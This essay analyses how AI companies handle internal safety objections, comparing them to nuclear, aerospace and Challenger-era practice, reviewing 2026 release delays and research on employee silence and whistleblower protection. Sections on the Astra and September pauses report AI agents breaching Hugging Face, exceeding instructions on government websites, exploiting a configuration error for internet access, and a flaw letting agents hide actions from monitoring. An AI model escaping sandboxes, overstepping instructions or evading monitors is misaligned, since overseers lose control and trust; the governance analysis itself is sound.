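Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels for reporting a disagreement from channels for resolving one. A reporting channel makes leaders aware of an objection but does little to oblige them to respond. A resolution channel, like the nuclear regulator's, leads to a decision. Government agencies tend to use resolution channels for technical disputes, where a panel can examine the evidence. The State Department and the Department of Energy also have dissent channels. Some agencies' channels exclude contractors, and such a channel would not have helped Thiokol's engineers, who were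 contractors.

An employee can get a fair hearing and still lose. Michael Peck, formerly the regulator's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process in 2013 to argue that the plant should close until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his argument in 2014, and then his appeal. Peck may have been wrong about the danger, but he got a reasoned answer from people who had studied the question, and outsiders could later read both sides.

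Fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using dissent channels, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, and retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies prohibit it. The government's Office of Special Counsel has called it "untested" whether whistleblower law covers people who use these channels. A small number of filings could therefore mean that staff agree with their managers or that they are afraid of them. An agency could learn more by comparing the promotions and appraisals of people who file with those of similar colleagues over time.

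Panels are also too slow for some warnings. The US government has had a separate system for urgent intelligence, called CRITIC, since 1959. Any official can write a CRITIC message, which takes priority over other traffic and goes to all its recipients, including the president, at the same time. In its first year, the system cut the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could have reached Aldrich well before the Challenger launch, which took place about twelve hours after the conference call about it ended.

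### What AI companies can copy

These industries often give safety officers a reporting line that bypasses the people who want to launch, a budget those people do not control, protection from removal, and a written answer to each objection.

An AI company could have its head of safety report to the board and let the board set the safety budget, including the computing power for tests, without settling any scientific dispute. The Aerospace Corporation can check a rocket independently because it has its own laboratories and engineers. An AI safety team would similarly need its own chips and full access to the model, or it would have to judge the launch from the product team's evidence.

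Protection from removal is almost as easy to copy. A rule that only the board could dismiss the head of safety, and had to record its reasons, would have made it harder to remove someone in Moore's position. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, while the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve for one. Eight years may be too long in a field that changes this fast, because the company could be unable to replace an expert whose knowledge had gone out of date. A term of three or four years would still outlast many product launches.

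Written answers are the easiest of the four to introduce and probably the best place to start. If Thiokol's managers had been required to attach Boisjoly's objections and their replies to the launch recommendation, NASA could not have thought the company was unanimous. Reviewers can explain their disagreement in writing without settling on the probability of an accident. But an AI company would need a much faster procedure than the nuclear regulator's, because a panel that takes months would often finish after the model's successor had launched.

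The technical authority transfers less well to AI companies, because it needs accepted standards to enforce. The nuclear regulator requires evidence that a reactor design would have a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. AI companies have not agreed on a comparable figure, and their testers may disagree about whether a score has crossed a threshold. An officer with sole power to grant waivers would therefore spend much of their time deciding what the standard meant. That could still be better than leaving the interpretation to the product team, but the officer's decisions would look more like personal judgment than rule enforcement, and executives would find them easier to challenge.

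Thiokol's rule against flying outside past experience is even harder to apply to AI. A shuttle could wait for a warmer day, but a more capable AI model is always outside past experience, so the same rule would forbid every major release. A company can instead limit how far each release goes beyond the last, for example by giving a new model fewer users or less access to other systems. But this risks normalisation, because each small step looks safe next to the one before. The safety team should compare each new model's faults with the company's original standards, and require the company to decide again whether to accept a fault each time it recurs.

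The short record also makes it hard to tell whether any of these arrangements work. Ellul and Yerramilli had data on 72 banks for up to 16 years, including a financial crisis. There are only a few leading AI companies, and they keep changing their rules and have had few serious accidents to compare. For some time, they will have to borrow designs from other industries without being able to measure the benefit.

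A safety objection needs less evidence when a mistaken halt would do little harm. Workers on Toyota's production lines can pull a cord to stop the line if they suspect a fault. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar power for technical staff who see signs of extreme danger while a model is training. Any of them could order a short halt, but a longer one would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally from the board. A malicious employee could use this power to sabotage the project, but the need for senior approval would limit the disruption to about an hour. Halting a public launch is more disruptive because customers and competitors notice, so a company might let any tester hold a release for a day and require the head of safety to approve anything longer.

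## When has internal pressure delayed or stopped an AI release?

AI companies have held back models several times, mostly in 2026. Sometimes staff objected or a model crossed a threshold in the company's framework. In other cases an accident alarmed the leadership, or a launch looked bad for business. Companies usually announce a delay without describing the argument behind it, so outsiders have to infer which of these mattered most.

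### Chatbots held back before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but let the public try it only in limited demonstrations. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of the researchers behind LaMDA, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a wider release. Executives refused, saying at least once that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both researchers left and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

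Caution also suited Google's business. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, told employees in December 2022 that Google had more reputation to lose than a small startup, CNBC reported. A chatbot that invented facts could have damaged trust in the search engine that earned most of the company's money. ChatGPT's success made it riskier for Google to have no chatbot. Less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Google opened Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, even though its own reviewers thought Bard was not ready. The LaMDA delay is therefore weak evidence that Google's safety process could stop a launch the company wanted.

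Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. The company said in a 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic had no scaling policy yet and no accident had forced the decision, so its leaders probably relied on their own judgment. The company may have given up an early lead in the chatbot market. But only Anthropic has described how it made the decision, and a company about a year old would have struggled to serve millions of users anyway.

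Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is a form of the marginal-risk argument, and a company that relies on it will stop waiting as soon as a less cautious competitor releases a comparable model.

### Releases to a few customers first

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run on their own computers. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that the delay was indefinite and that Altman justified it by saying the company could not take the model back after release. OpenAI finished its extra tests and released the model in early August. A delay is easier to defend when a release can't be reversed, because the usual argument that the company can fix problems after launch doesn't apply.

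As a compromise between launching and waiting, Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 large technology companies in April 2026, in an initiative called Project Glasswing. The model had uncovered thousands of security flaws in software, and an attacker could have used the same ability. A week later, according to AFP (2026), OpenAI announced that it too would give its latest cybersecurity model only to a limited number of partners.

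According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the restriction did not follow from any requirement of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's leaders made a judgment about one dangerous ability, and no public account credits a staff protest. The restriction also cost Anthropic fairly little, because it could still work with some of the customers most likely to pay for such a model. OpenAI's similar decision a week later suggests that companies can follow a competitor's restraint, just as they follow its launches, at least when both face the same obvious danger.

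### Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI's delays in August 2026 are the best evidence that a framework can slow a company down. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal.

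OpenAI made the rating itself, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, instead attributes the rating to cybersecurity researchers. OpenAI did not name who decided or say whether its Safety Advisory Group had recommended slowing down.

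OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different periods, though news reports described a single pause. Some work stopped in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before anyone had raised the Critical rating. The dates below come from the company's announcements, including *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| What OpenAI held back | When it stopped | When it resumed |
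|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, in runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models meant for release | After the same incident | After two weeks |
| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | 7 August | As each project met the rules; many were still paused on 18 August |
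| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Astra's public release | Slowed from 7 August | 3 September |

The accident caused the two-week pause, since OpenAI used that time to secure the systems in which it trained its models. The framework contributed more to the later restrictions on Astra, which had not taken part in the breach. OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The two causes are still hard to separate completely, because OpenAI's leaders read Astra's test results a few weeks after their own agents had attacked another company. They might have found an ambiguous result less alarming in June.

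The delay produced some measurable improvements. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model involved in the breach. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed these tests itself. Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the trick requests, and the company relied on other protections to catch those.

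OpenAI then released Astra 27 days after first announcing the possible Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The framework had influenced the release's timing and protections. The most complete halt of the summer was to another model, which had played a key role in the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never released or publicly named that model, and deactivated it afterwards.

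A less noticed change gave OpenAI staff more power to interrupt work. Under monitoring rules OpenAI announced in August, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert when a critical security boundary has likely been breached. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Like workers who pull the cord on Toyota's production line, they can stop work without first proving that something is wrong. The rules apply to training and testing inside the company, where a pause does not affect customers.

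### The September pause and the withheld model

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again on 25 September 2026. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. In October the company attributed the pause more specifically to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The configuration error is probably the better explanation of the immediate reason, because OpenAI could fix it by pausing and securing its systems, while the incidents on government websites had happened months earlier.

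During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after six days. The company announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several flaws from a review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

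On 28 September, three days into the pause, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the release of a new version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the clearest case of staff objections delaying a finished model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the delay to security concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorized behaviour.

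The timing has more than one explanation. Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day, an obvious occasion to launch a model, so the company gave up some publicity by waiting. But its president, Greg Brockman, was expected at a White House meeting on AI the same day. It would have been embarrassing for OpenAI to release a model that tended to exceed its instructions just after admitting that other agents had done so on government websites. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, which customers could keep using. By December they had a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

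The researchers' concerns were still sincere and important, and without them OpenAI might not have known it had a reason to wait. But they were asking for a delay that would do the company little harm, in a week when executives had strong reasons to agree.

### An earlier warning that failed

OpenAI employees had much less success earlier in the year. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two of them emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), based partly on those messages, reports that executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no further safeguards afterwards, according to 杨's Chinese summary of the Times report, *消息称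 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve its safety work faster.

OpenAI's own statements support the substance of the warning. In August, the company acknowledged that it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It later reported that, in tests run after the Hugging Face breach, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. OpenAI seems to have had suitable protections but not to have used them where the breach began. Those protections included more than monitoring, so acting on the emails might not have been enough to prevent the breach.

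After the breach, OpenAI expanded its monitoring at considerable cost. The employees' argument was much the same as before, but executives had now seen an accident happen, and anyone who wanted to skip the extra checks had to justify doing so.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic also paused some training after incidents involving its own agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day. By then, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking for ways to pace automated AI development.

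On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, which sets it apart from OpenAI's pauses.

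Amodei may have been responding partly to his employees, but he presented the delay as company policy, and there is no public record of a dispute that forced it. The delay may also have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so much of the progress toward the next model does too.

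That estimate measures only part of the benefit. If six weeks of security work prevents a breach, the delay is worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But the estimate does show that counting weeks of delay can mislead, because a company can postpone the most visible step in building a model without much slowing the research behind it.

### Weaker promises

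While making these decisions, the companies were also loosening the rules that might have required such decisions. Anthropic's original 2023 scaling policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. Voss summarises Kaplan's reasons as competitive pressure and the need for enough flexibility to remain viable.

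Kaplan's argument has some force. If the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones will build the most capable models, and the public may be no safer. A promise that executives expect to break under pressure is also worth less than a modest one they intend to keep. But the old rule was most useful when competition was intense, because that is when a head of safety most needs more than personal influence. Under the new policy, Anthropic could delay its training in November but did not have to.

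OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The revised framework dropped that limit, and experts disagreed about whether the update as a whole was an improvement. Astra might have passed under the old rule, because OpenAI rated the risk that remained after it added safeguards. But the company would have had to argue that safeguards had reduced a model with Critical abilities to a medium risk, a specific claim that its safety staff could have contested. Under the current framework, they can contest only whether the safeguards are sufficient.

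Companies that make commitments together may also face legal trouble. In September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The lawsuit may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to prefer loose, separate pledges.

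### What the successful delays have in common

In each of these cases, someone with the authority to delay the model agreed to do so. There is no public example of safety staff stopping a major release against a chief executive's settled wishes. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives had a sound argument but no ally with that authority. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had the support of the head of safety systems, who publicly defended the delay.

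The company could also usually cite something more specific than a general worry. OpenAI had a threshold it had written years before Astra, and Anthropic had a list of software flaws Mythos Preview had found. Evidence like this helps an executive explain a delay to investors and customers, and makes the objection harder to dismiss as a matter of one employee's temperament.

The companies could also absorb the delays. OpenAI's lasted days or weeks, often while an older model stayed on sale, and the company could describe the work that would end them. Executives can much more easily agree to fix a training environment before restarting than to stop until someone proves that the model is safe. These cases are therefore poor evidence of what a company would do if its staff asked it to accept a year's delay or abandon its main product.

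Public cases probably understate how often staff succeed. A tester who persuades a manager to wait three days rarely makes the news, and Mira Murati's insistence on a review of GPT-4 Turbo became public only because of a lawsuit. Staff also objected to OpenAI's planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which the company postponed. To show the unreported successes, companies could publish, for each model, how often staff asked for more time and how often they got it.

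An employee who wants to delay a launch has the best chance with a narrow request that identifies the failed test or the threshold at stake, proposes a fix, and estimates how long the fix would take. A senior ally should see the request before the launch date becomes public, while a delay would still cause little disruption.

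## Why do employees who see a danger stay silent?

Many employees who notice a danger never tell anyone with the power to act, so a safety committee can't weigh their objections or respond to a narrow, well-timed request for a delay. Management researchers and psychologists studied this silence in ordinary workplaces long before anyone studied it at AI companies.

### How silence spreads

In *Organizational silence* (2000), Morrison and Milliken, two management professors at New York University, used the title phrase to mean that employees widely withhold information about potential problems. They wanted to explain why whole workforces keep quiet, rather than why one timid person does.

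One explanation is that managers discourage employees from speaking up. People dislike criticism, and managers tend to see it as less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many managers also assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Such managers rarely ask for feedback, so employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

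Employees can also overestimate the risk of speaking up. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* imagines somebody who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may connect the two events even if they are unrelated. Managers may then take the employees' silence for consensus, as happened at the end of the Challenger conference call. Thiokol's engineers had argued against the launch earlier that evening, but nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the company's new recommendation to launch.

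In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important with their bosses. Most gave more than one reason for staying silent.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
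| Their own inexperience, short service or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming somebody else | 20% |
| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

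Fear of retaliation ranked surprisingly low among the reasons employees gave for staying silent. More of them worried about their reputation among coworkers, and Milliken and colleagues explain why that worry is reasonable. Once people think of someone as a troublemaker, they hear even an innocent question as an attack. They share less information and cooperate less with that person, who then does the job less well and eventually gets a poor appraisal that looks deserved. A rule against retaliation would not prevent this, because it can happen without any manager deciding to punish anyone.

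The study doesn't reliably show how common silence is, because the researchers recruited the interviewees from part-time MBA classes and told them that the study was about speaking to superiors. Most of the issues were everyday ones, such as an incompetent colleague, and only a fifth of the interviewees mentioned a question of ethics or fairness. People may be more willing to report a grave danger. But 26 of the 34 believed that others knew about the same problem and were keeping quiet too, so a manager who hears nothing can't conclude that nobody has noticed.

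### What people predict and what they do

In 2012 the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange published an experiment in which a stern, formally dressed experimenter made an unethical request of 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam. He first asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then told them a made-up story about a study in Rome in which six people had spent time unable to see or hear anything. In the story, all six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had refused to stop when two of them asked him to. Also in the story, he wanted to repeat the study on students, and a university committee was still deciding whether to let him.

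The experimenter asked the student to write an enthusiastic message persuading the friends they had named to take part. The message had to use at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and it could not mention the harmful effects. The student had three minutes alone to think, then moved to a second room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from the research committee. The experimenter left the student there for seven minutes. The student could write the message, refuse, or report the research anonymously by putting a form in the mailbox.

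The psychologists also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do and what a typical student at their university would do.

| | Obeyed | Refused | Reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 149 students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| What 138 others predicted they would do | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What those 138 predicted a typical student would do | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

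Of the 149 students, 123 wrote the message, including nine of the 14 who reported the research. Only five of the 26 who refused to write it reported the research. Most of the other 21 had made up their minds in the first room and took little interest in the forms in the second. An employee who quietly moves off a project they consider dangerous is in a similar position, because they no longer take part but the project continues.

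Personality tests did not distinguish the students who obeyed from those who refused or reported, though the last two groups were so small that only large differences would have shown up. The students also had little to lose, since they were taking part for €7 or course credit and could stop at any time without penalty, although the experimenter did mention paid work in future. Careers and contracts therefore cannot fully explain why people stay silent.

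The students had only minutes to decide, and some may have thought it reasonable to leave the matter to a committee already looking into it. An employee usually has longer and can consult colleagues. We can't infer from the experiment what share of AI researchers would report a danger, but it is a good reason to distrust their predictions of what they would do. A company that asks its staff whether they would speak up will probably get answers closer to the second row of the table than the first.

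In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a meta-analysis of the predictors of whistleblowing, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they had reported it. Because the study compares predictors, it does not show how many people who intend to report go on to do so.

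*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia about reporting serious fraud or corruption. Those who had suspected it at their current company said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it. Both groups also rated how much they feared consequences at work, a superficial investigation and a leak of their identity.

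In Oelrich's main comparison, fear was about four times as strongly linked to silence in real cases as in imagined ones. For each extra point on the five-point fear scale, employees were about 8 percentage points less likely to have reported a real case. The difference between real and imagined cases almost disappeared in one alternative calculation, and people who kept quiet may remember being more frightened than they were. Senior and long-serving staff were no more likely to report than others, which doesn't fit well with the explanation given by the New York interviewees who blamed their low rank. Reporting was more common at companies where employees knew of measures such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct or training.

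### Dangers that break no law

The employees in Oelrich's survey knew that fraud was a crime. AI researchers who see a danger often can't be sure that anyone is breaking the law, because developing a dangerous model may be legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that it is unclear whether American law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government in advance that the company's agents could escape from a test and reach Hugging Face's systems. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies and campaigns for such protection.

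Even a company's breach of its own frontier safety framework may not be the kind of wrongdoing that whistleblower law covers. In 2025, AIWI's *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* warned that employees who reported such a breach would have no protection unless their company had given them an enforceable right to protection. California has since passed a law covering the gravest risks, but employees there must still judge whether a danger is grave enough to qualify.

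Without a legal standard, employees have to rely on their own judgment of evidence that experts dispute. About half the insiders who answered an AIWI survey were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, according to the introduction to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Koch. A researcher who sees a model do something alarming may not know whether the safety team has already seen and fixed it, and would look foolish in front of experts for raising a problem that had been fixed.

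Staying silent for a while can also be the right decision, as when a tester reruns an ambiguous test before telling the chief executive about it. Silence becomes a problem when the employee waits for certainty that the available tests cannot provide. Companies could make this less likely by inviting staff to submit questions as well as accusations, since "has anyone checked this?" is much easier to write than "this launch is dangerous".

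Some engineers are sure they have found a problem and still do nothing. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily identify inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives and support to act. The findings may not apply fully to the companies building the largest models, because the engineers worked on many kinds of system.

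### Secrecy between teams

AI companies limit who can see their most sensitive work, partly to stop competitors and foreign governments from stealing it. This also leaves fewer people who could raise an alarm. If each person who knew about a danger had a 9.4 per cent chance of reporting it, as in the Amsterdam experiment, and decided independently, the chance that at least one of ten people would report it would be 63 per cent. With two people, it would be 18 per cent. Real colleagues influence each other, so these figures are only an illustration.

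Secrecy can also keep employees from seeing that separate faults add up to a serious problem. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) describe this at the aircraft maker Boeing. Whistleblowers there had each seen safety hazards but did not know about one another, so none could give a complete account, and Boeing found it easier to dismiss their complaints one at a time.

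An AI company has good reasons not to open every project to all staff, since a stolen model could be dangerous. But it could give a few safety specialists access to every team and tell employees who they are. An engineer could then ask a specialist whether another team had seen the same fault, without learning what that team was building.

### Loyalty, rivals and a small job market

Many people join AI companies because they want the technology to turn out well, and they may think their own employer is the most careful one. They could then conclude that criticising their employer in public would mainly help a worse competitor. Rosie Campbell signed the letter supporting Sam Altman's return for a similar reason, as she expected Microsoft to care less about safety.

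The argument that criticism would help a rival that seems worse is sometimes correct, but it can excuse silence about almost anything, because some rival nearly always looks worse. It also applies only to public criticism, since a competitor gains nothing when an employee warns a director in private.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that employees may also censor themselves in front of outside reviewers because they all benefit from a release or a rise in the company's value. Legal risk could add to this, since a record that the company knew about a harm and did not respond could help prove negligence in court. An employee who puts a concern in writing may therefore seem disloyal to colleagues who have done nothing wrong.

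Employees who want to train the largest AI models have few other places to work, and a reputation as a troublemaker could follow them from one company to the next. In a recent survey, AIWI counted six companies as frontier labs: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

But these companies also compete fiercely for talented people. Microsoft offered a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow Altman, and Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever both started companies after leaving. The small job market probably deters junior staff from speaking up more than it deters famous researchers. Even so, Sutskever, then an OpenAI director, sent his complaints about Altman in a disappearing email.

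### What insiders have told AIWI

AIWI has collected the most direct evidence from people inside these companies. The Cognitive Revolution reported that most of the insiders in AIWI's earlier survey did not know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page calling on companies to publish those policies, quotes some of the answers. One person found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The interviewees in New York had similar fears in 2003.

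A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if an employee took part in training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, the company was discouraging people from learning about a procedure meant to protect them. It could solve the problem by making the training compulsory, so that attending it would reveal nothing.

AIWI's campaign page doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, so its survey findings are better evidence of what some insiders think than of how many think it. People who answer a survey about whistleblowing are probably more worried than their colleagues, although the most frightened may not answer.

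AIWI designed its later survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Any employee of the six companies can take part. The core survey takes about five minutes and an optional extension another ten. The questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them, how the company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for. To exclude impostors, AIWI asks about trivial details that only insiders would know.

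The invitation to AIWI's survey promises "no metadata collection" but later says that AIWI will "monitor metadata on survey completion" to detect false answers. AIWI may mean two different kinds of data, but a nervous employee could easily stop there. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results. If the companies asked all their staff similar questions and published the answers, there would be much less doubt about who had chosen to respond.

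The Information reported that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for published policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also describes the letter, as well as more welcoming responses from other companies.

AIWI has documented 22 cases of AI insiders speaking out, and 16 of them (73 per cent) were anonymous. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which covers 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, only 13 per cent of the whistleblowers reported anonymously. The two collections are not directly comparable, because AIWI's anonymous insiders spoke through journalists and the older cases may be ones that became well known. But the gap is large enough to suggest that AI employees are unusually reluctant to be identified.

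Some people speak up despite their fear. Everyone in those 30 cases spoke up, even though social pressure, fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40 to 80 per cent of the cases.

### Shares that employees cannot sell

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares that "vest", or become theirs, gradually over several years. Employees who leave or lose their jobs normally forfeit their unvested shares. Even vested shares are hard to sell while the company is private, because they don't trade on a stock exchange. Employees have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, often to an investment firm, and the company can usually decide when it takes place, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

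Suppose a researcher has $1 million of unvested shares and $2 million of vested shares that they have not been able to sell. Dismissal would cost them the unvested shares. If the company also excluded them from the next sale, they might be unable to sell the vested shares for years, and those shares could lose much of their value in that time. The researcher can work this out without being threatened. The amounts could be much larger at OpenAI, where the chief operating officer's estimate in November 2023 averaged about $33 million per employee.

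Shares can also give employees a reason to speak up. A serious accident could destroy much of a company's value, so employees who own shares should want the board to hear about dangers. The timing weakens this incentive, because a successful launch may raise the price at the next share sale, while an accident may never happen. Shares probably discourage public warnings much more than private ones, because a private warning need not lower the share price.

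OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock market listings in 2026. A listing would reduce a company's control over former employees' share sales, because they could sell vested shares without its help once any initial ban on staff sales ended. Current employees would still lose unvested shares if they were dismissed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had put vested shares at risk too. The Information reported that departing employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, to keep equity they had already earned. Those who refused could lose most of what they had been paid.

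Agreements that stop employees from speaking out after they leave affect more than the people who sign them. Former employees know what happened inside the company and no longer depend on it for a salary, so they would normally be the safest people for a journalist or regulator to ask. A lifelong agreement removes them as a source, and current staff hear of fewer people who spoke out and suffered no harm.

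Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later told the New York Times about the Bing test in India, refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He was willing to lose it to keep his right to warn the public about the technology he had helped build.

OpenAI backed down within days of the press coverage. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that the company apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Even if OpenAI never used the provision, it could still have kept employees quiet, because they had to decide whether to sign without knowing whether the company would enforce it.

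Wilson and colleagues credit the change to the "Right to Warn" letter, which Kokotajlo and 12 other people published in June. But OpenAI had already started backing down in May, so the press coverage is the better explanation. Kokotajlo's refusal mattered because it gave journalists a named person and a sum of money to report. He could also afford to risk $2 million, which some of his colleagues could not, and a company should be willing to reconsider a contract before an employee takes that risk.

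### The "Right to Warn" letter

The 13 signatories were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
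2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees discuss risks publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

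The first principle directly addresses OpenAI's exit agreements. The second would help people who fear being labelled more than being fired, although colleagues in a small team might still guess who wrote a report.

The fourth principle is the one companies have the best grounds to resist, because an employee could decide that a process had failed just because it rejected their concern. The signatories partly met this objection by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. A company and its employees could still disagree about whether the process was adequate, so an independent organisation would be better placed to decide.

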